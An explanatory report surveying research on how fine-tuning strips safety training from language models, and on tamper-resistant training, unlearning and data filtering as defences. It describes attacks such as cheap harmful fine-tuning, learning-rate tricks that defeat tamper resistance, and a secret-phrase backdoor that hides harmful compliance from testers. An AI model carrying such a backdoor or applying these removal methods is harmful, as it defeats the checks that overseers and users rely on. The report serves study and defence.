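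In another of their experiments, which is closer to safety training, they took models that write short children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists, and then trained them to use twists again. Two of these models started the retraining with twists in 12% of their stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen a story with a twist. After 30 steps, the two used twists in 44% and 56% of their stories, and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the shares were 81% and 69% for the two, and 44% for the control. The control caught up only later, so the other two had evidently kept much of the ability.

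These models were tiny, and none of the tasks involved refusing anything. The researchers also changed the weights in much smaller steps than in the original training, as developers usually do when fine-tuning. When they used larger steps and data without the shortcut, the model's internal calculation changed. The experiments show that fine-tuning often leaves an ability in place, but they don't show that it can never remove one.

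Researchers who study larger models still disagree about the mechanism. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites work that traces the weakness to the first few tokens of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists two other explanations, that safety training may be inherently brittle or that the original model may be hard to change. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data still recognise harmful requests as harmful but comply with more of them. That fits the wrapper account well, because only the link between recognising harm and refusing weakens.

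### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

The best-known early measurement comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They tested the fine-tuned models on 330 harmful instructions, which they wrote in 11 categories based on the companies' lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that got a 5.

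Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. Ten examples raised Llama's rate from 0.3% to 50%, and 50 raised it to 80.3%. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the models had changed how they treated harmful requests in general, not just memorised a few forbidden answers. Another ten examples, designed to make the model obedient but containing no openly harmful text, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 0% to 87.3%.

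Both models are long out of date, but other researchers soon got similar results with larger ones. One was the 70-billion-weight model mentioned earlier, whose safety training was undone with less than $200 of computation. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), it went from refusing all unsafe instructions to refusing about 1%.

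A harmfulness rate measures how willing a model is to comply with harmful requests. A grader can rate a detailed answer as maximally harmful even if it would fail in practice, so a regulator can't use the rate to determine how much dangerous capability the fine-tuning released.

### Measuring willingness and knowledge separately

Dombrowski and colleagues addressed this with their Safety Gap Toolkit, which multiplies a model's score for knowledge by its score for willingness to answer. They applied it to two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

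The researchers measured willingness with 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Another AI model wrote the questions, and an automated grader decided whether each reply complied. They measured knowledge with an existing test of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but mostly harmless facts. They counted whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability as its answer, without waiting for it to state a choice, so even a model inclined to refuse received a knowledge score.

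They then fine-tuned the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The table shows the biology results for Llama-3 before and after fine-tuning. The scores in the last two columns are derived from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

| Weights | Knowledge questions right | Dangerous requests answered | Knowledge × willingness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
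| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning hardly affected knowledge at any model size. After fine-tuning, the largest model scored twice as high as the smallest. The released versions had scored 0.03 and 0.01 respectively, so someone who tested only those might conclude that the two models were about equally safe.

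The gap between scores before and after safeguards are removed is smaller for the 70-billion-weight model because it already answered 18% of the dangerous requests as released. Without safeguards, it still scored higher than the 8-billion-weight model. A regulator worried about misuse should therefore look at the score after removal as well as the gap, since a model with poor safeguards can have a small gap and still be dangerous.

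Part of the growth with size comes from willingness, which rose to 80% in the largest model but only 58% in the smallest. The growth in knowledge is larger than it looks, because guessing among four choices gets 25% right. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it gets k + (1 − k)/4 right. On that assumption, the smallest model knew about 43% of the answers and the largest 80%.

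The Qwen family shows a different pattern, with a restoration gap that mostly grew with model size. The smallest model answered 74% of the dangerous biology requests as released. Fine-tuning made it less willing to answer and less accurate, so an attacker would do better with the released version, and the gap for this method is zero. The gap was 0.03 at 1.5 billion weights, 0.41 at 7 billion, 0.62 at 32 billion and 0.60 at 72 billion. It grew largely because the larger models refused more requests as released, so fine-tuning had more refusals to remove.

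The restoration gap depends on the best that someone could do within the budget, so any one method of removal gives only a lower bound. Dombrowski and colleagues also tried a method that edits the weights directly, with no training. It gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama model a gap of 0.73, more than fine-tuning gave the 405-billion-parameter one. They could not make it work on the largest model. The figures for different sizes therefore partly reflect how well a particular method worked.

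Fine-tuning lowered the smallest Llama model's quality score on harmless trivia questions from 0.80 to 0.58, but the largest model's score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Editing the weights barely affected quality. The knowledge score showed none of the damage from fine-tuning, because a model can pick a letter without being able to write a coherent answer.

Multiplying knowledge by willingness also gives only a rough estimate. It assumes that a model is as accurate on the dangerous questions it answers as on harmless multiple-choice ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will be too high if this assumption is wrong. A good score on facts about viruses also does not show that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work. The models had fairly simple safeguards, and two model families are too few to establish a general rule about size.

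There is less evidence on more recent large models, but it also suggests that safety training can be undone. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026) tested models from four open-weight families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as agents that use tools to carry out tasks. Its intervention, which required no fine-tuning, cut refusal rates on harmful tasks from 29–85% to 3% or less and left general knowledge largely intact.

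### Losing safety by accident

People who fine-tune a model for ordinary work can weaken its refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of harmless instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama's rose from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. These increases are much smaller than those from harmful examples. Refusals weakened more for malware and fraud than for some other subjects, so a developer who checked only a few categories could miss the problem.

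Including refusals in the fine-tuning data may not prevent the loss of safety training. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples with only safe responses, many of them refusals of harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered none of the dangerous biology questions before fine-tuning and 86% of them afterwards.

Fraser and colleagues examined how reliably researchers can measure the safety lost in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, and repeated each run five times with a different random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training examples. With some additional runs, they had 150 versions to test. They gave each version 440 unsafe instructions, and an automated grader recorded the share that the version fulfilled.

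Harmfulness rose substantially with both models and both collections, but how much it rose depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, Llama models that differed only in their random seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the instructions, a difference of about 40 requests. Testing the same model twice could also give different results, because models normally choose their words with some randomness. One model rebuked the user for requesting racist abuse, then wrote the abuse when given the same request again.

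Given a nine-point spread, a model fine-tuned with a new safety method could score five points better than one fine-tuned without it, even if the method did nothing. Fraser and colleagues recommend running each version several times, even if this means testing fewer models.

They also tested whether the loss comes from the act of fine-tuning or from the content of the data. They had Llama answer the questions in the two collections, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It lost far less safety than when it was fine-tuned on the original answers, so new content seems to matter more than the act of fine-tuning. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) likewise cites findings that the choice of harmless examples affects how much safety a model loses.

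The size of the rise is harder to interpret because it is unclear which versions of the two models were tested. Fraser and colleagues describe both as instruction-tuned, but the download pages they link to carry the names of the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction training. Such versions often fail to fulfil harmful requests because they ramble rather than refuse. If the study used them, some of the measured rise came from the models learning to follow instructions, and less of it from the loss of safety training.

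### What people have published

Han and Takahashi studied how ordinary fine-tuning had affected safety outside the laboratory, in models that people had shared on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models. They tested derivatives of two small models on 15 public benchmarks and scored safety from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer answers.

The eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B group averaged 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's safety-trained version, with individual results ranging from a loss of 17.5 points to a gain of 6.2. The four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B averaged 0.7 points higher than the original, but they also refused far more harmless requests. Among larger models, four Llama derivatives with 8 billion weights gained 1.4 points and four Qwen derivatives with 27 billion lost 2.3.

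The sample can't show how common such losses are among public models. Han and Takahashi began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models and selected mostly those with good documentation. Careful developers may write better documentation, so this selection could make the losses look too small. But the researchers also deliberately included unsafe variants, such as a model trained on harmful data, which could have the opposite effect. One of the eight Llama models is the version from before Meta's instruction and safety training, not a derivative. It had the biggest loss, and without it the average falls from 4.9 points to 3.1.

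The safety scores are doubtful. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. A Llama variant whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored 1.9 points below the original. The removal may have had little effect, but more probably the test was poor at detecting it. Meta's own version scored only 56 out of 100, so it had less safety to lose than the models in most laboratory studies.

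The study shows that someone who downloads a derivative model can't assume it is either as safe as the original or less safe, so each version needs its own test. But a good result would be weak evidence that the version won't be misused, because the next owner can fine-tune it too.

### Downloaded weights and a company's service

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples and gets access to the altered model, but the company keeps the weights. The company can inspect the examples, test the altered model, monitor how the customer uses it and close the account. These controls let it remove some altered forms from R_b(x), the set of everything someone could make from the product with a budget b. Once people have downloaded the weights, only the budget limits that set.

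These powers only help if the company uses them, however. In 2023 OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded, although GPT-4 classified all of them as harmful when the researchers asked it. OpenAI had apparently tightened its controls by June 2025. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, the model became less harmful, whereas the same datasets had made GPT-3.5 Turbo more harmful. OpenAI's log included an entry for a safety evaluation. The company also warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for producing political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten questions in their safety test.

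Screening the data has limits, since harmless examples can weaken refusals too. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that such examples can pass a filter for toxic content entirely. Researchers have also disguised harmful examples as innocuous ones. A company can test the finished model, but a customer may have trained it to pass. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. The harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the phrase and 63.3% with it. A customer who hid such a phrase from the company would have built a defeat device much like Volkswagen's.

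Even then, the company could notice the misuse and withdraw the model. Nobody can withdraw weights that people have copied to their own computers, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes removing safeguards from those copies as far cheaper and irreversible. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where monitoring would make the search harder. They also note that many users have neither the skill nor any reason to remove safeguards. But as with Fortify and the mining software, one skilled person can publish an altered model that everyone else only has to download.

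### Does it matter that nobody intended it?

Nvidia chose the A800's interconnect speed because of the export limit. AI developers, by contrast, use safety training because they want their models to refuse, and none of these studies suggests that any developer chose a weak method so that users could undo it. A safety-trained model is not a defeat device, because it treats testers and ordinary users alike.

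A developer's intent doesn't change what a refusal test can detect. The test measures only the version of the product that the developer presents, just as testing a single chip doesn't measure a cluster of chips. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 0.03 to 0.68 after fine-tuning on 51 examples, and would have done so whether Meta had been careless, cynical or sincere.

Blame depends on what a developer could foresee as well as what it intended. In early 2023 a developer might reasonably have been surprised that ten examples were enough to undo safety training. A developer that publishes weights in 2026 has had three years of results to read, and some developers discuss the risks openly. Thinking Machines, which had just released two open-weight models, acknowledges in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that such models carry misuse risks and that release is irreversible.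 It argues for releasing models in stages. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports a test of gpt-oss after deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

Other developers have disclosed much less. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta or Alibaba had tested their models with the safeguards removed, and no published safety evaluations from DeepSeek at all. A developer that reports only the released model's refusal rate is not falsifying anything, but if it knows how easily others can change that rate, it should at least say that the figure applies only to the unmodified model. A developer with that knowledge is in the same position as a chip maker whose own tests show that the official criterion badly understates what its chip can do.

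*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a safeguard on public weights to survive deliberate attempts to remove it by fine-tuning. The safety training in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 would fail that standard.

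## Attempts to make a restriction on a model last

A restriction on a model with published weights lasts only if fine-tuning fails to restore the capability or the weights contain nothing to restore. Researchers try to achieve the first with tamper-resistant training, which prepares a model to withstand later modification. For the second, they use unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, and filtering, which keeps the knowledge out of the training data.

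| Approach | What the developer changes | What the developer claims | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training | How the finished model responds to fine-tuning | Fine-tuning within a stated budget won't restore the capability | One attack within the budget that restores it |
| Unlearning | The finished model's weights | The weights no longer contain the knowledge | The model gives facts that it should have lost and that nobody has taught it again |
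| Filtering | The text the model learns from | The model never acquired the knowledge | The model picks up the subject much faster than one that never met it |

A model protected in any of these ways may score no better than guessing on a test of hazardous knowledge. The differences between these methods appear only when somebody tries to restore that knowledge.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

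*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known method of tamper-resistant training, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first applies a simple form of unlearning, then trains the model against simulated attacks. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps (adjustments of the weights) and measures how uncertain the copy still is about such text. The developer then changes the original model's weights so that the next attacked copy will be more uncertain, while trying to keep the model's handling of harmless text the same. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds.

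TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on multiple-choice biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 28.1%, where guessing gets 25%. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, accuracy rose to an average of only 35.2%. The same attacks brought a model protected by an unlearning method from 31.2% back up to 64.9%. But TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

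In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the attacks with the original software, running each five times with different random seeds. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third restored accuracy to about 45%. With its most successful seed, each attack restored accuracy to more than 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

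The published figures fell within the range of the five runs, so they were not wrong. But an attacker needs only one success. If an attack works one time in three, five attempts have a 1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87% chance of at least one success.

TAR seems to have worked partly by destabilizing the start of fine-tuning, when the first adjustments to the weights were so large that they probably damaged the model. The attack succeeded much more consistently when Qi and colleagues started with tiny adjustments, increased their size over 100 steps, and then gradually reduced it. An attacker would be likely to try this because it is a common remedy for unstable training.

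An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% in the standard format but over 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies. A second version fixed this, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 5% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74% for the unprotected model.

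According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers had claimed it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The current version of the TAR paper, which cites their critique, claims resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, so their results don't refute the narrower claim, but an attacker has little reason to stop after a few hundred steps.

### TamperBench

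Results for different defences were hard to compare because developers had each chosen their own attacks and measures. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

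The researchers used nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data to imitate an accident, and one altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights. For each model and each kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the setting rated most harmful for one Qwen model cut its score from 59% to 18%, which would make the model of little use to an attacker.

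The measure of harm, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The most effective kind fine-tunes a model on harmful requests worded so that following instructions conflicts with its safety training. It produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.81 to 0.82, so attackers gain little from the more elaborate method.

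The model family made little difference either. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93.

TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's worst score by 0.12, but the model's MMLU-Pro score had fallen from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Some of that fall came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

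TamperBench's published results cover defences that make a model refuse, but not models that lack the knowledge to answer. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) concludes that current defences are weak because they leave in place the harmful knowledge from the first stage of training.

### Does unlearning remove anything?

Unlearning is supposed to solve that problem. One method runs training in reverse on hazardous text, so the model gets worse at predicting it. Another, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the weights so that hazardous text produces meaningless activity inside the network, which still processes other text as before. Both can sharply lower a model's score on hazardous questions.

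A low score may mean that the weights have lost the facts, or that the model still holds them but can't use them. Fine-tuning the model on the same facts won't show which is true, because if it then answers correctly, the attacker may have taught it the facts again.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied unlearning to facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. A model that had really lost the remaining facts would have to guess.

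For knowledge from the first stage of training, fine-tuning the unlearned models brought their accuracy on facts the fine-tuning didn't teach back to at least 88% of the original model's. That percentage includes lucky guesses. For example, if the original model gets 75% of four-choice questions right, the unlearned one gets 66% after fine-tuning. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores gives (66 − 25)/(75 − 25) = 82% of the knowledge restored.

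Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, restored almost all of the original performance by training unlearned models on unrelated data, so an attacker may not need related facts. They also found that rephrasing the questions alone could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

### Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

Two models can behave almost identically even though only one has hidden knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by training one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text, until the two matched almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

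They also trained a new model, with random starting weights, to copy the same English-only outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Both copies were trained on the same outputs, so the first must have learned Korean faster because of what remained in its weights.

To test whether a restriction removed knowledge or only hid it, let R be the least fine-tuning that brings a protected model up to a chosen score, and let L be the amount needed by a comparable model that never had the knowledge. A ratio R/L near 0 means the knowledge is hidden, and a ratio near 1 means it is absent.

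Suppose the target is 70% on a test of hazardous biology. A control model, trained the same way but without any text on the subject, needs 400 million tokens of fine-tuning to reach that score.

| Invented model | Tokens needed to reach 70% | R/L | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 2 million | 0.005 | Hidden knowledge |
| Filtered | 360 million | 0.9 | Almost no knowledge |
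| Tamper-resistant, standard attack | 600 million | 1.5 | Something obstructs the fine-tuning |
| The same model, attack with a gentler start | 4 million | 0.01 | Hidden knowledge |

The last two rows describe the same model, so R has to come from the best attack anyone can find. A ratio well above 1 is a warning sign, because a model that merely lacks knowledge of a subject should not be harder to teach than the control.

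If suitable text costs $500 per million tokens to collect, restoring the unlearned model costs $1,000 and restoring the filtered one costs $180,000. Teaching the control, which starts from nothing, costs $200,000, so the filtered model saves an attacker only a tenth of that. The filtered model still has a restoration gap for anyone with $180,000 to spend, but the model itself contributes very little to closing that gap.

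A suitable control is difficult to obtain because it must match the protected model in size and general training, and a second training run for a leading model could cost many millions of dollars. Developers can get an estimate from smaller models, or use Deeb and Roger's method, which requires only the model before and after unlearning.

Lee and colleagues also turned their finding into a defence. A developer applies unlearning, then uses distillation, which trains a fresh network to copy the result. In some of their tests, the new network resisted relearning almost as well as one trained on filtered data. Many developers already distil large models into ones that are cheaper to run, so the extra step would add little expense. A variant that only partly scrambles the old network took 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining from scratch. However, the language models in these experiments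 had only about 100 million weights, and one of the unlearning methods gave noticeably weaker results on arithmetic.

### Filtering the training data

The limits on graphics cards that lasted longest came from leaving parts out, and filtering training data applies the same idea to a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text about hazardous biology and some with that text filtered out.

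Their filter had two stages. They first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on topics related to biological threats, and a program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents in the main stage of training contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model that sorts text, which judged whether a document was about hazardous biology or only mentioned, say, a pathogen.

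The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones did not receive less training.

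Filtering caused no observed loss of ability outside biology on tests that included general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues had to repair an existing test, because a model could score 46% on it just by choosing the longest answer. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

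The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

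Each run of the attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which costs roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more. They expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing. The dataset they used and its test questions cost their makers over $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

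That obstacle could shrink. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once a bad actor has a model that can help with the engineering, tamper resistance is mostly a matter of making tampering harder. One person could also publish the collected text for others to use, much as McKay gave away Fortify.

### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

An attacker can also avoid fine-tuning by supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The filter had removed facts from the models but left their ability to read, and software that finds such passages automatically would make this easier to exploit.

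Circuit breaking made models much worse at using these passages, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Other researchers had found that models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to manipulate.

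### Follow-up studies in 2026

There is no published evidence yet on larger models. *Deep Ignorance* used models far smaller than today's leading ones, trained only until the unfiltered version got about half the questions right on a standard hazard test. Two follow-ups in 2026 used even smaller models and removed medical knowledge instead of weapons knowledge, because small models learn too little about weapons for a useful test.

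Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights after removing individual medical words and phrases from the training data. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size.

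Their fine-tuning results were more modest. The model trained without medical words needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had undergone unlearning to match the unfiltered model on medical text, while the model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also took one training step in reverse, after every 50 ordinary steps, on some of the medical documents they had filtered out. The table shows how much fine-tuning their largest models, with about 1 billion weights, needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

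| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Removing words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, with reverse steps during training | 2.09 million |

Even the last figure is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to train the model. It is also far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies set different targets. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, probably well before it can answer medical questions. A claim that a model withstands a given amount of fine-tuning therefore means little without a definition of failure.

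The reverse steps made the capability about twenty times harder to regain than filtering alone did. If the filtered model is the control, the method must be obstructing new learning as well as leaving knowledge out. Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the best learning rate and schedule they could find, which is a fairer test than TAR first received. A different kind of attack might still work.

### What defenders lose

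The same knowledge is often useful for both attack and defence. A vaccine researcher needs to know how a virus evades the immune system, and a model that can't help someone make the virus more dangerous may not be able to help the researcher either. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much, and the lack of loss they observed was in subjects outside biology.

The smaller studies suggest that removing one subject does worsen a model's performance in neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi measured how low a probability their models gave to the correct answers to test questions. In their largest models, removing medical documents worsened this measure by 1.27 for medicine, about a third as much (0.44) for biology, and 0.03 for general subjects. Rathi and Radford found only a slight loss in biology when they removed words and phrases instead of whole documents,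 so a more precise filter may reduce the problem.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model as a service could restore some of the missing knowledge for trusted users by connecting the model to a database of sensitive material. This relies on the model's ability to use facts supplied in the prompt, which attackers can also exploit. With an open-weight model, nobody controls who supplies the material, so filtering favours whoever has better access to it. A public health laboratory usually has better access than a lone attacker, but a hostile government may have as much as the laboratory. If the relevant papers are free online, filtering does little to hinder either legitimate users or attackers.

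Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtering a subject out of the training data makes a model worse at recognising questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical words refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of harmless requests. The model trained without medical documents refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, which would make it hard to permit one branch of a restricted subject and refuse another.

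The objection is hardest to answer in computer security. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, and a model can learn that skill from ordinary programming text. A filter strict enough to prevent this would probably remove much of the text that makes the model useful to programmers.

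## Tools, extra computation and combinations of models

Filtering, unlearning and tamper-resistant training all affect a model's weights. Without changing the weights, a user can make a model more capable by connecting it to tools, letting it work for longer or using it together with other models. Several AI laws use the amount of computation spent on training to identify models that need closer attention, and that measure can leave out these gains.

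### What tools and scaffolds add

A model with a search tool can answer questions about events after its training, or about a subject that its developer filtered out of the training data, if the software finds the right page and puts the text in the prompt. To multiply two ten-digit numbers unaided, a model has to predict the digits one after another, and it may get some wrong. With a code tool, it only has to write a line of code, and the computer does the multiplication exactly.

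A scaffold helps most with long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model completes the task 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. Now suppose a scaffold catches every mistake and lets the model retry the step once, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole task 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. Someone who tested the model only on single steps would measure 90% and learn little about either result.

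A model can reason for longer without outside software. It does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so it does little calculation on a hard question if it answers at once. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it calculates more and can build on what it has already written, but the user pays for the extra tokens.

### Fifty attempts at a 5% chance

Users can also ask again, just as an attacker can repeat an attack on a tamper-resistant model. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

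1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 40% in 10 attempts and 92% in 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A user who stops at the first success or after 50 failures makes about 18 attempts on average.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, each with the same 5% chance of success. In practice a model may fail the same tasks every time. Suppose it succeeds on half its attempts at 10% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is still 5%, but 50 attempts at each task solve only about 10% of the tasks. One attempt per task gives 5% in both cases, so an evaluator has to repeat the attempts to tell them apart.

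The user must also be able to recognise success. That is easy for a program that has to pass a set of tests, but a beginner who asks for a laboratory procedure may not know which of 50 versions would work. Picking one at random brings the chance of success back to 5%. With an imperfect check that passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, picking from the answers that pass raises the chance to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 34%.

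The same calculation applies to an attacker who risks discovery with each failure. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of being discovered, and discovery ends the attack, the attacker succeeds 34% of the time even with unlimited attempts.

When a user loses little by failing and can easily tell when an attempt has succeeded, a lower success rate mainly means the user has to try more times. For example, a safeguard that cuts the success rate from 5% to 1% per attempt raises the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of success from 45 to 230.

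### Expressing the gains as training computation

Researchers measure the benefits of search, reasoning and repeated attempts on different tests, which makes them hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model was trained with computation C, and C′ is the estimated training computation a model without the improvement would need to match its score with the improvement, the gain is C′/C.

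Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computation to train, so the tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The fine-tuning added about 0.1% to Toolformer's training computation.

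| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on three kinds of test | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
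| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above 5. Many of the figures are minimums, because the researchers found a larger model that the improved one beat but none that it matched exactly.

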